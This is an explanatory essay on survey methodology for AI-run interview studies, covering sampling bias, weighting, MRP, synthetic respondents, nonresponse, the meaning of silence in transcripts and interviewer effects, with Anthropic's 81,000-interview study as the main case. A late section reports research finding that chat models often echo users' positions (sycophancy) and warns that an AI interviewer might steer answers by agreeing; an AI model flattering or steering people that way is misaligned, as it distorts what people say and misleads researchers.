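In the spring of 2021, two very large American surveys asked adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the government was counting the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared the surveys' results with the government's count, a check that is rarely possible for samples this large.

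| Survey | Responses | Error against the official count, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points too high |

A third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 respondents a week, but it recruited its panel carefully and its estimates stayed close to the official figures. The textbook margin of error for the Facebook survey's 250,000 answers is about 0.2 points, and its actual error was roughly eighty times that. Bradley and colleagues calculated that its estimate could be no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people.

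If the true share was about 60% and people reported their vaccinations honestly, an error of 17 points means that vaccinated adults were roughly 2.2 times as likely as unvaccinated ones to end up in the data. That is worse than the last row of the table above, even though the question has no obvious connection to Facebook.

Nonresponse was also part of the problem. The Census Bureau drew its sample from a list of nearly all American addresses, but fewer than one in ten of the people it invited responded. Meng's correlation does not separate people the sampling frame missed from people who did not respond.

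Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who worked on the Facebook survey, replied that they had designed it to follow changes over time and differences between places, not to estimate the national level. This is a fair defence, and Anthropic could make a similar one, because its monthly survey could detect changes in opinion even if the level is off. But the defence works only if the bias stays constant. The Facebook survey's error grew during the spring as more people got vaccinated, so the survey exaggerated the trend as well as the level.

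### Weighting

The most common remedy is to give more weight to participants from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. The simplest form of this is poststratification, in which the researcher averages the answers within each group, then combines those averages, weighting each by the group's share of the population.

Suppose 80% of participants are under 40, compared with 40% of all adults. Among participants, 60% of the younger group and 40% of the older group are hopeful about AI. The raw estimate of the hopeful share is 56%, and weighting by age changes it to 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48%. Now suppose that in both age groups, participants are ten points more hopeful than adults of that age in general. The true figure is then 38%. Weighting has removed eight of the eighteen points of error, and the remaining ten are adjustment error.

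Weighting assumes that participants resemble the rest of their group in the opinion being measured. It also requires participants from every group that matters. About 2,000 of Anthropic's interviews came from Sub-Saharan Africa, where roughly a tenth of the world's adults live, so a weighted world figure would count each of those people about four times. But they are all Claude users with internet access, so no weight can make them represent the region's adults who have never used a chatbot.

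The evidence on demographic weighting is discouraging. The Facebook vaccine survey was still off by 17 points after its team adjusted for age and sex. The Census Bureau also adjusted for education and race, and its survey was still off by 14 points.

A British study supports the same conclusion. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports that researchers led by the London School of Economics surveyed 7,755 people through seven recruitment services, including opt-in panels, the microtask platform Prolific and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to CMOtech UK, the researchers removed bots and duplicate accounts and applied the same targets and weighting to every sample, using age, gender, education and voting history. Voting intention still differed by as much as 20 points between services. If an LLM summary draws on people recruited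 through a single channel, readers cannot see such differences.

Researchers can partly check their weights by including questions with known answers, as Pew Research Center (2023) did when it compared types of online sample. For example, official records show that Trump won 47% of the 2020 vote, so a survey that estimates 42% has an error of −5 points. An AI interviewer could easily ask a few such questions. Large errors would be a clear warning, but small ones would be only mildly reassuring, because a sample can match the country's voting record and still contain far too many people who like chatbots.

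### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Ordinary weighting becomes unreliable when there are so many groups that some contain only one or two participants. Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) avoids this problem. The researcher first fits a regression model that predicts a person's answer from traits such as age, education and region, using data from similar groups to improve the estimates for small ones. The researcher then predicts the average answer for every combination of traits and averages these predictions, weighting each by its census count.

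MRP can work well. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (2015), used it on a survey of Xbox users, 93% of them men, and tracked the 2012 presidential race about as well as conventional polls did. It helped that they knew how each user had voted in 2008, because past votes predict new ones very well and the national distribution of past votes is known. Opinion about AI has no such predictor. The closest may be how often someone uses AI, but a sample of Claude users includes nobody who never uses it.

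Cerina and Duch's study is closer to an LLM summary, because a language model produced the data. They collected X accounts that had mentioned Trump or Biden before the 2020 election. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, to guess each owner's age, sex, income, education, past vote and current choice from the account's recent posts and profile. Finally, they applied MRP with 117,844 combinations of traits, mostly using census data.

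They recognised that this would not be enough. MRP assumes *ignorability*, meaning that once the model accounts for people's traits, whether they are in the sample is unrelated to how they vote. The assumption fails if Democrats of every age and income are more likely to post on X than similar Republicans. When they simulated this kind of selection, plain MRP's average bias was 9.3 points larger than with random sampling.

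Cerina and Duch adapted a correction by the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng. If a party's supporters are 1.5 times as likely as everyone else to enter the sample, the researcher divides the predicted odds of supporting that party by 1.5. In the simulations, this cut the extra bias to 1.5 points. But to calculate this ratio, the researcher must already know the party's true share of the population. Cerina and Duch took that share from the national polling averages of the website FiveThirtyEight, so conventional polls supplied the national level of support and the X accounts mainly showed how the states differed from it.

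The method's estimates of the Republican lead in each state compare with the election result as follows:

| Data | Average error in the lead | Typical size of error | 90% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,459 X accounts, labelled by the model from ten posts each | −5 points | 6 points | 65% |
| 30,154 X accounts, labelled by the model from five posts each | −9 points | 10 points | 14% |
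| X accounts, labelled by crowdworkers | −9 points | 11 points | 47% |
| American National Election Study, a high-quality survey | 0 points | 3 points | 100% |
| FiveThirtyEight's forecast | −4 points | 5 points | 88% |

With ten posts per account, the result was nearly as good as FiveThirtyEight's, which is impressive for such cheap data. The sample with nearly seven times as many accounts did worse, and its intervals almost never contained the true value, partly because the model had fewer posts to read. But Cerina and Duch's simulations also showed intervals becoming less reliable as self-selected samples grew, as happened with the labour ministry's app users.

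The 6-point error is larger than the typical 3-point error from adding the true national swing to each state's 2016 result, which requires no posts from X. However, nobody knows the true swing before an election. The X data explained only 22% of the variation between states in how far the Democratic vote departed from that uniform swing, compared with 62% for FiveThirtyEight.

In a sample of 1,000 accounts, the model would also put about 590 more people in the top income bracket than human labellers would. Poststratification depends on such traits, so wrong guesses can put people in the wrong cells. Even so, the model's labels led to better election estimates than the crowdworkers' did, and nobody knows the account holders' real incomes.

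For opinions about AI, the equivalent of a polling average would be a good probability survey that asks the same question as the interviews. A developer could then take the national percentage from the survey and use the interviews to explore how opinion differs between groups.

### Simulated respondents

If nobody from a group took part, a researcher can use a language model to simulate its members' answers. The researcher gives the model a profile, such as a 71-year-old retired farmer with no home internet, and asks it the survey question. When the profile comes from a real person's earlier answers, vendors call the result a "digital twin". The method assumes that the model has learned how people in the group would answer this question now. That assumption is risky for people who write little online and for questions that no earlier survey asked.

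*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* compared ChatGPT's simulated answers with a major American election survey. The overall averages were similar, but the simulated answers varied less than the real ones and often showed the wrong relationship between people's traits and their opinions. The same prompt also produced different results over a three-month period.

Newer models also did poorly in the Pew test that Smith (2026) reported in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. Smith writes that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. These errors make the models especially unhelpful for filling gaps, because that requires the average of one particular group, which the models get wrong.

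Tests by Verasight show the size of such errors more clearly, though the company sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an early test in which the simulated totals on familiar political questions were within 4 points of the human ones. The errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest groups. The totals were closer because errors in opposite directions cancelled.

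Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that simulated respondents were off by about 2 points on Trump's approval and on voting for Congress, which pollsters measure constantly, but by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic polls had a typical error of 8.3 points on the margin in 14 Senate races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages.

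Twins are also poor copies of individuals. In 19 preregistered studies, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins' answers with those of the people they were built to imitate and found a correlation of only about 0.2.

The London School of Economics study reached a more favorable conclusion. Its simulated audience, from the company Electric Twin, fell within the range of the seven human samples on most questions. Electric Twin supported the study, but a bigger problem is that the test was weak. When human samples differ by up to 20 points, it is easy to fall within their range, and the result reflects the poor quality of online samples as much as the quality of the simulation.

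Simulated answers are safer when a researcher corrects them with real ones. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, using four small models and four ways of generating answers to questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the simulated answers missed the true average by 35% to 86% of its value, depending on the method.

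The correction uses a small number of real respondents for whom the model also simulates answers. Suppose the model estimates that 70% of the whole population would say yes. For 100 real respondents, it predicts that 68% will say yes, but only 45% do. The prediction is 23 points too high, so the researcher subtracts 23 from 70 and reports 47%. Krsteski and colleagues also gave the simulated answers less weight when they predicted the real ones badly. With 100 real respondents, the average error fell to between 3% and 5%.

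The simulated people added very little precision. Krsteski and colleagues found that combining them with the 100 real respondents made the estimate about as precise as one from 101 to 107 real respondents, depending on the method, and 114 in the best single case. The real respondents could be used to correct the estimate because the researchers had picked them at random from the population they wanted to describe. A hundred volunteers recruited through a pop-up would bring their own bias into the correction.

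## Who did not answer, and what does silence in a conversation mean?

A person in the sampling frame can still go unheard by declining the invitation, breaking off partway through, or finishing the interview without mentioning a topic that researchers later count. All three happen with questionnaires too, but a skipped question on a questionnaire leaves a blank that anyone can count. In a conversation transcript, a view that never came up looks the same as a view the person doesn't hold.

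### Declining the invitation

A response rate is the number of completed interviews divided by the number of eligible people whom the researchers tried to interview. A low rate doesn't have to mean a large bias, because the bias depends on how closely willingness to answer goes with the opinion in question. Let p be each person's probability of responding, with an average of p̄, and let Y be 1 for people who hold the view and 0 for everyone else. The expected bias in the share of respondents who hold the view is then approximately

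bias ≈ Cov(p, Y) / p̄

This resembles the third step of Meng's derivation, with a probability of taking part in place of a yes or no.

Suppose half of the people invited are hopeful about AI, and 6% of the hopeful respond, compared with 4% of the rest. The response rate is 5%. The average of p × Y is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, so the covariance is 0.03 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the bias is 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.10. As a result, 60% of respondents are hopeful, compared with 50% of the people invited. If reminders raise the two rates to 60% and 40%, half of the people respond, but the bias is still 10 points. If both groups respond at 5%, there is no bias.

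A high response rate limits the error from nonresponse. When 90% of people respond and the true share is 50%, nonresponse can't shift the result by more than 5.6 points, even if all the missing people are on the same side. With a 5% response rate, it could shift the result by as much as 50 points.

Low response rates have often done less harm than survey researchers feared. In 2006 Scott Keeter and colleagues compared Pew Research Center's usual five-day telephone survey, which had a 25% response rate, with a longer and more persistent one that reached 50%. They found no statistically significant difference in 77 of 84 comparisons, and the other seven differed by 4 to 8 points. This suggests that people who respond only after extra effort answer much like those who respond readily, but it gives little information about the half who never responded to either survey.

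The chatbot pop-up that recruited the 81,000 participants invited people to a conversation about "Your vision for the future of AI", according to *anthropic research subject #80,508*. That participant accepted because they build technology and were curious about the interviewer. People who are bored or annoyed by AI had good reason to close the window, so willingness to answer was probably related to opinions about AI. An invitation that didn't name the topic would have weakened this link.

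Some people also decline because of the interviewer rather than the topic. OpenResearch's *Can AI help surveys keep up with how people work today* describes an employment survey that offered its 2,120 respondents a conversation with a chatbot. 65.8% accepted, compared with about 79% in an earlier pilot on stress. About a third had agreed to take a survey but declined to talk to an AI. Losing this group would be a problem in a study of attitudes to AI, since dislike of AI is one obvious reason to refuse.

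### Breaking off

Completion rates for AI interviewers vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different numbers. In the second wave of the study in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an automated interviewer contacted 104 adults. Seventy picked up, 41 stayed past the introduction to start the questions, and 30 finished. The completion rate is therefore 73% of those who started, 43% of those who picked up, or 29% of those contacted. In the first wave, only 32% of those who started the questions finished them. The researchers improved the interviewer technically between the waves, but they also treat the length of the questionnaire as a main influence. Because only 41 people started the second wave's questions, the 73% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

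Short text chats lose fewer people. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that could ask at most one follow-up after each open question. Of the 1,998 people who began, 195 (about 10%) left before the end. In the group that the chatbot asked for more detail, 660 answered the first question, 630 the second and 612 the third, and 601 finished. About half of these losses came between the first question and the second.

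Assigning people to a spoken interview led to many more dropouts. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to talk about migration with an AI by voice, by text chat, or in whichever way they preferred. Only 571 (55%) reached the main analysis. The researchers lost about a quarter of the participants because they relied on people to type in an identification number and could not match some interviews to survey records. Most of the other missing participants had broken off, and these dropouts were concentrated among people assigned to voice. Participants who could choose overwhelmingly picked chat.

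Records lost to typing mistakes may not be missing at random, because people who struggle with computers are more likely to mistype a number and may also have different opinions. People without a quiet room or a working microphone are also more likely to have their answers lost, and their opinions may differ too.

A short chat can keep most of its participants, while requiring them to answer by voice deters many. It is harder to say whether an AI interviewer keeps more people than an ordinary web form. Barari and colleagues had even their comparison group answer in a chat window, and both they and Wuttke and colleagues recruited from online panels, whose members are used to finishing surveys. Good ratings from participants don't settle the question either, because the people who disliked the interview most may have left before rating it. Many of the German participants who finished the AI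 interview and rated it well still said they would prefer a standard survey next time.

People can also say less as a conversation goes on, without leaving it. In the German chats, answers grew shorter after about the tenth turn. The participant in *anthropic research subject #80,508* reached the question about concerns in their eighth message and first mentioned the wider economy in their tenth. Fatigue could therefore have reduced the number of fears people mentioned.

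### What silence can mean

Suppose a researcher searches the transcripts for worry about job loss and finds none in one of them. The participant may have no opinion. They may have one that didn't come to mind that day, or that they would have given if asked. Or they may have avoided the subject, perhaps because their employer had just announced redundancies. A researcher who only counts mentions treats all of these cases as if the participant had answered "no".

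The same transcript from *anthropic research subject #80,508* shows that what a participant mentions can depend on the interviewer's next question. Claude never asked whether the participant worried about losing their job. But when it asked whether they had already seen AI systems override people's wishes, they objected to people who want autonomous systems to "replace broad swaths of the economy". With a different follow-up, they might not have mentioned the economy.

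If the coding is perfect, the arithmetic is simple:

share who mention a view = share who hold it × chance that a holder mentions it

| Share who hold the view | Holders who bring it up | Share who mention it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | One in three | 20% |
| 60% | Three in four | 45% |
| 30% | Four in five | 24% |

The first two rows could be the same worry in two studies or two countries. A reader of the published figures would conclude that the worry is more than twice as common in one as in the other. The last row could be a rarer view that its holders feel strongly about, and it would rank above the first even though half as many people hold it.

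The chance of a mention also depends on how many questions the interviewer asks. Suppose 60% of participants hold a view, and each question gives a holder a one-in-three chance of mentioning it. After one question, 20% of all participants will have mentioned it, and three follow-ups raise this to 48%. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* reports an experiment in which 2,243 American adults discussed immigration or tariffs. A chatbot that could ask up to three follow-ups got more information from people than a standard survey did. The interview mode also matters, since participants averaged about 609 words in the German voice interviews and about 300 in the chats.

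This makes regional comparisons risky. Anthropic found that 18% of participants in Sub-Saharan Africa expressed no concern about AI, compared with 8% in North America, and that concerns were generally less common in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. People there may well worry less, but shorter answers would also lower most of the counts. Comparing answer lengths by region would be an easy way to check.

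Wuttke and colleagues make a serious case for counting mentions. They argue that a printed list can suggest ideas to people, whereas an open conversation shows which considerations they already have in mind. On this view, what people raise first is a sign of what matters most to them, and silence about a topic is also a result. In their interviews, only 1% of the passages from supporters of the AfD, a far-right party, dealt with humanitarian considerations, compared with 12% for supporters of Die Linke, a left-wing party.

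That is good evidence of how the two groups talk about migration, but it doesn't show what share of AfD supporters would agree that refugees deserve protection. A count of mentions can support the sentence "20% brought up job loss", but not "20% worry about job loss", which is the version that tends to appear in headlines.

### The economics of AI, from people who happened to mention it

Anthropic's April 2026 companion analysis of the 81,000 interviews shows how much the treatment of silence can matter. The analysis was about work, but the interviewer had not asked directly about most of what it measured. Claude used the transcripts to infer people's occupations and career stages, how much AI had raised their productivity, who gained from this, and whether they felt their jobs were at risk.

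Many transcripts had no answer to some questions. Claude could infer a career stage for only about half of the participants. It found no clear indication about productivity in 42% of the interviews, and only about a quarter of the interviews included any mention of who benefited from the gains.

Anthropic treated people who hadn't mentioned a subject in two ways. It left them out of its results on productivity and its benefits. For fear of displacement, it kept them in and in effect counted them as unworried, since it reports that one fifth of *respondents* voiced the concern.

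| Finding | Published share | Share of whom | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI let them do new kinds of task | 48% | People who mentioned productivity | About 28% |
| AI made them faster | 40% | People who mentioned productivity | About 23% |
| Employers or clients ask for and get more work | 10% | People who named a beneficiary | About 2.5% |
| Worry about economic displacement | About 20% | All participants | About 20% |

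(The first two figures in the last column assume that the people who mentioned productivity are the 58% whose interviews gave a clear indication.)

With everyone in the denominator, the figures are 28% for new abilities and 20% for fear of displacement. Comparing the published 48% with the 20% would make new abilities look more than twice as common. Readers can't calculate the share who feared displacement among only those who discussed the subject, because Anthropic doesn't report how many people said their job was safe.

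The average productivity score was 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 2 means no change, and Anthropic describes 5.1 as "substantially more productive". That average must cover only the 58% of participants who gave a clear indication. If AI had changed nothing for the other 42%, the average for all participants would be 3.8. Of all participants, 3% reported a negative or neutral effect, which leaves 55% who reported a gain, or 95% of those who gave a clear indication. If we take Claude's labels at face value, the true share of all participants who gained could be anywhere from 55% to 97%, depending on the 42% who were silent. Leaving them out means assuming they are like the others, which seems optimistic, since people whose work AI has transformed are more likely to bring it up.

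Silence could also affect the analysis's main finding, that people in jobs where Claude does more of the tasks feel more threatened. The most exposed quarter of participants mentioned a threat to their own job three times as often as the least exposed quarter. Greater fear could explain this gap, but some of it may arise because the more exposed participants had more opportunity to mention their fear. A software engineer who uses Claude all day will probably spend much of the interview talking about work, while a nurse who uses it to plan holidays may never bring up work at all.

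flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* (2026), a hostile blog post, draws attention to several of these denominators and accuses Anthropic of designing the study to produce favourable results. The denominators deserve the attention. The accusation is harder to sustain, because Anthropic prints the 42% and the quarter in the article itself. It also warns that its measures depend on "what respondents happen to mention" and recommends confirming the findings in structured surveys. The post adds that 61% of participants had no occupation label. If so, the comparison between occupations covers about 31,000 people rather than 81,000.

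### Asking, following up and publishing the denominator

The simplest way to find out what silence means is to ask a closed question after the open one. Wuttke and colleagues gave participants standard survey questions on migration after the interview, when the questions could no longer influence what participants volunteered. If 20% of participants raise a worry unprompted and 60% then select it from a list, the researcher can report both figures to show how readily the worry comes to mind and how common it is. In its survey of Americans, Anthropic gave respondents a list of 20 possible harms and asked them to flag each one that concerned them. Leaving a harm unflagged is much stronger evidence that a person isn't concerned about it than not mentioning it in conversation.

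A large project doesn't have to ask every participant every question. If Claude had ended each of the 80,508 interviews by asking about three of the thirteen main concerns, chosen at random, each concern would have received about 18,600 answers. That is enough for a margin of error below one percentage point for the participants as a group.

The closed question should offer balanced choices instead of asking for a yes. In the study by Barari and colleagues, a chatbot asked people to confirm how it had categorised their answers. They chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, although human coders thought that label was right for 10% to 40% of the answers, depending on the question.

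The researchers can draw a random sample of the people who declined the invitation and ask them one or two short questions, by email or for a small payment. In the earlier example, 5% of people took part and 60% of them were hopeful. Among the 95% who declined, the true share is about 49.5%. Combining the groups in proportion gives 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 49.5, or about 50%, which is correct. Some people will refuse again, so the correction will rarely be this exact, but even a few hundred replies would show whether the original bias was large.

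Publishing the denominator takes almost no effort. The AAPOR task force led by Rothschild and colleagues lists the number of human respondents among its required disclosures. An LLM summary needs more than one number for the whole project, because the base can change from one sentence to the next. Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, an essay on the 81,000 interviews, reports that 88.1% of participants gave a substantive answer about their concerns. If Anthropic calculated its shares from those people alone, the 26.7% who worried about unreliability were 23.5% of all participants. Readers shouldn't have to guess which base was used. A project should publish how many people saw the invitation, began, finished and answered each main question, and give the number who raised a subject beside every percentage that depends on it.

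## Does a conversation with an AI interviewer record what people think?

Even when a participant answers, the transcript may misstate their view. Survey researchers call this measurement error and trace it to the question, the interviewer, the respondent and the setting. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely accepted model of how people answer. The respondent works out what the question means, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement and turns it into an answer. Each stage can go wrong. For example, a person who hears "AI" may think only of chatbots, remember only last night's news, or soften the answer because the interviewer seems keen on the technology.

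### Wording and a middle option

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compares five recent American surveys about AI. All five recruited people at random, which makes the effects of the questions easier to see.

Pew Research Center asked whether people felt more concerned or more excited about AI, and offered a middle answer. It found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm, 34% said good and 11% gave neither answer. The negative shares are almost the same, but Quinnipiac's positive share is nearly four times Pew's.

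Perhaps most people who choose a middle option lean mildly positive when they have to pick a side. The comparison can't prove this, because Quinnipiac polled by telephone in March, Pew polled its online panel in June, and their questions covered slightly different things. Someone can be more worried than excited about a technology and still expect it to do more good than harm. To isolate the effect of the middle option, a pollster would have to randomly assign people to versions of the same question with and without it.

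The direction of opinion is much more stable than its size. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, though the ratio was 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's poll and almost six to one in Pew's. Strong feelings were also mostly negative in an Ipsos survey, where 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". It is therefore safe to report that more Americans are negative than positive, but a figure such as "9% are positive" needs to appear with the survey question.

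A closed question can also suggest an idea to people. When Quinnipiac asked in September how concerned Americans were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", 73% said somewhat or very concerned. In the 81,000 interviews, where nobody suggested the idea, 6.7% raised existential risk. These figures come from very different populations and very different tasks. Roser interprets the 73% as people who believe that the risk exists. That goes slightly beyond the question, since "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give when a pollster brings up extinction.

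### Order, and opinions that move during the interview

The experiment by Austin and colleagues, in which a chatbot discussed immigration and tariffs with American adults, also varied the order of questions. Some participants answered a closed question and then explained their answer to the chatbot, while others had the conversation first. The order changed the reasons they gave. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if the closed question came first, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the conversation came first. About nine of the 41 reasons that the researchers tracked differed significantly between the two orders, when chance alone would produce about two.

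The conversation also moved people's opinions a little. Ohio State University reports that participants who had justified their first answer to the chatbot gave slightly more extreme answers when asked the same question again. On a seven-point scale, the average shift away from the midpoint was 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. The immigration shift is equivalent to one person in sixteen moving one point away from the midpoint. An effect of this size would hardly change a survey's main findings, but the exchange was short, and a longer interview could have a larger effect. The order of questions could also have affected answers in the 81,000 interviews, which asked about hopes before fears.

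### One interviewer for everyone

Human interviewers influence answers through their tone, their phrasing and what they choose to follow up. Survey researchers measure this with the intra-interviewer correlation, *r*, the share of the variation in answers that comes from who asked. If each interviewer conducts *m* interviews, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

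design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Suppose *r* is 0.01, meaning the interviewer accounts for 1% of the variation. If 200 people conduct 50 interviews each, the design effect is 1.49, and the 10,000 interviews are as precise as about 6,700 independent ones. If one interviewer conducts all 10,000, the design effect is about 101, and the interviews are only as precise as 99 independent ones. This calculation applies to an AI interviewer if the researchers could just as easily have chosen another model or prompt.

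Rothschild and colleagues suggest measuring *r* for AI interviewers by treating each combination of model and settings as a separate interviewer. A project that uses only one combination can't estimate *r*, however many people it interviews.

The choice of model can greatly change how an interview goes. Wuttke and colleagues had tuned their instructions for GPT-4o, but OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before they planned to start interviewing. With the same instructions, GPT-5 let conversations drift and asked so many follow-ups that interviews ran far too long, so the researchers kept GPT-4o. Even a single model doesn't treat every respondent alike. The chatbot in the tariff experiment had instructions to ask at most three follow-ups but sometimes asked more.

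There is a good argument for flexible follow-ups, because identical words can mean different things to different people. Research on human interviewers going back to the 1990s found that letting them clarify a question reduces misunderstanding. Wuttke and colleagues add that people who choose the same point on a scale may have quite different reasons. They imagine three opponents of immigration who would give identical answers on a questionnaire: one is struggling to find a flat, another likes his immigrant colleagues but thinks immigration is too high, and the third is repeating her family's view. But when a follow-up changes the subject instead of clarifying it, participants answer different questions, and the researcher adds up their answers as if the questions were the same.

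An AI interviewer may also lead people by agreeing with them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 chat models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. The median rate of sycophancy (echoing the user's position) was 50% under direct questioning and 79% when the user argued. Interviewees seldom argue, and researchers usually instruct an AI interviewer to stay neutral, so these rates don't carry over to interviews. However, they show a tendency that those instructions have to counteract. If the interviewer warmly endorses a participant's first worry, the participant has a reason to say more about it and less about the next one.

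In Anthropic's studies, the interviewer is Claude, the sponsor's own product. Anthropic tells participants beforehand how it will use their responses. Some people may be polite about Claude while they are talking to it, and others may exaggerate a complaint to get a feature fixed. These effects bias responses in opposite directions, and separating them would require comparing the results with those from an interviewer that has no visible link to the company.

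Anthropic also states that during the December 2025 interviews, Claude could draw on the earlier chats of participants who had turned on its memory feature. Two people who gave the same answer might therefore have received different follow-up questions because of something one of them had typed months earlier, and a reader of the transcripts could not tell that this was the reason.

### The NORC experiment

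The most detailed evidence on AI follow-ups comes from an experiment by Barari and colleagues at NORC, published in *Survey Research Methods* in August 2026. In July 2024, they surveyed 1,800 members of an online panel, using quotas for age, gender and education. They randomly divided the respondents into three equal groups. Everyone answered questions about the country's most important problem, the economy and their main source of news, and those with jobs also described their occupation. The control group received no follow-up questions. In the elaboration group, a chatbot could ask for more detail with questions such as "Could you be more specific?" In the confirmation group, the chatbot assigned the answer to a category and asked whether the category was correct.

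On the two opinion topics, the most important problem and the economy, the chatbot's requests for detail led to more answers that were specific and gave reasons. The human coders who judged this didn't know which group an answer came from. Relevance, completeness and clarity did not change. The chatbot followed up on at least 96% of answers, whether or not they needed more detail.

The longer answers used a more varied vocabulary, but their wording did not differ more from that of other respondents. The follow-ups therefore seem to have clarified what each person meant more than they widened the range of opinions in the sample. A generic request for more detail may not uncover rare views.

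The confirmation group shows how readily people accept a machine's account of what they said:

| Topic | Chatbot's categories that respondents accepted | Chatbot's categories that human coders thought correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96% | 91% |
| Reasons for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Main news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

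When the chatbot categorized respondents' reasons for their view of the economy, the coders rejected a third of its categories and the respondents rejected 4%. Even if the coders also rejected every category that respondents did, respondents accepted nearly nine out of ten of the categories the coders rejected. Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, the habit of saying yes to an interviewer. Some of it may instead be the coders' error, because they had to infer from the text what respondents meant.

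The totals were less distorted than one might expect from the table. Across categories, the rates in the confirmation group correlated at 0.75 to 0.88 with those in the other groups, and people who rejected a suggestion often chose a closely related category, such as inflation instead of jobs. A current model would probably make fewer wrong suggestions than this chatbot, which ran on a descendant of GPT-3, but a participant's "yes" would still be poor evidence that a suggestion was right.

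The extra questions were a slight burden on participants. Chats averaged six minutes in the elaboration group and three in the control group, and the first request for detail raised the dropout rate by two or three percentage points. Ratings of ease, frustration and satisfaction worsened by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The confirmation questions did not affect the ratings.

### Compared with a human interviewer

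In a 2024 study, one of the first controlled comparisons, Wuttke and colleagues found that AI and human interviewers obtained answers of similar quality, although the sample was too small for precise estimates. The review by Rothschild and colleagues also covers less favourable results. In a study of 399 participants, AI interviewers increased engagement but handled sensitive questions and complicated contexts less well than human interviewers. In another study, an "Interview Bot" for ethnographic work obtained meaningful answers but was weaker at building rapport and asking subtler follow-up questions.

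Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned university students to be interviewed by either a person or an AI about asking for help with their studies. Both kinds of interview were typed in the same chat window and followed the same guide. The AI asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time and collected roughly 65% more text per interview. Coders detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but with only 41 interviews the study could have missed a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students in the AI interviews skipped questions. The researchers discarded all four AI interviews from the first day because the system kept repeating questions and once produced long, irrelevant passages. They used a very small model that ran on their own computers, so these results probably understate what current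 models can do.

All of these studies measure the quality of the text, but a detailed, relevant answer can still be untrue. A better test is whether people's answers predict something outside the interview. Wuttke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland in which data from AI interviews predicted participants' behaviour six months later.

People may also be more honest with a machine. In a 2008 study, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau surveyed University of Maryland graduates about matters such as failed courses and checked the answers against university records. Graduates admitted the most on a web form, less to a recorded voice, and the least to a human interviewer on the telephone. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, therefore recommends them for sensitive subjects such as money and sexuality.

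There is little direct evidence for AI interviewers. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. For the same reason, some felt less need to explain themselves. Comfort, like satisfaction, is weak evidence of accuracy, as *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) acknowledges about its own questionnaire. A chatbot is also less private than it may feel, since Anthropic can store the December 2025 interviews for up to five years.

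Spoken interviews add further errors. In the first wave of *AI Telephone Surveying*, the system sometimes misheard uncommon words, and the respondent and the AI occasionally each waited for the other to speak.

### Answers that a language model wrote

Participants can also use chatbots to help write their answers. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed people on a popular platform for recruiting research participants, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. The researchers then had models answer questions from three studies that predated ChatGPT. The models' answers were more alike and more positive than the original human answers, especially when they described social groups.

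The uniformity of chatbot answers makes common views look more common and rare views look rarer. Suppose 30% of people mention job loss in their own words and 2% mention some unusual worry, while a chatbot mentions job loss in 90% of its answers and never mentions the other worry. If a fifth of participants paste in a chatbot's answer, the recorded share for job loss rises to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42%, and the share for the unusual worry falls to 1.6%. The sample would seem more united than it is, even though every participant was a real person.

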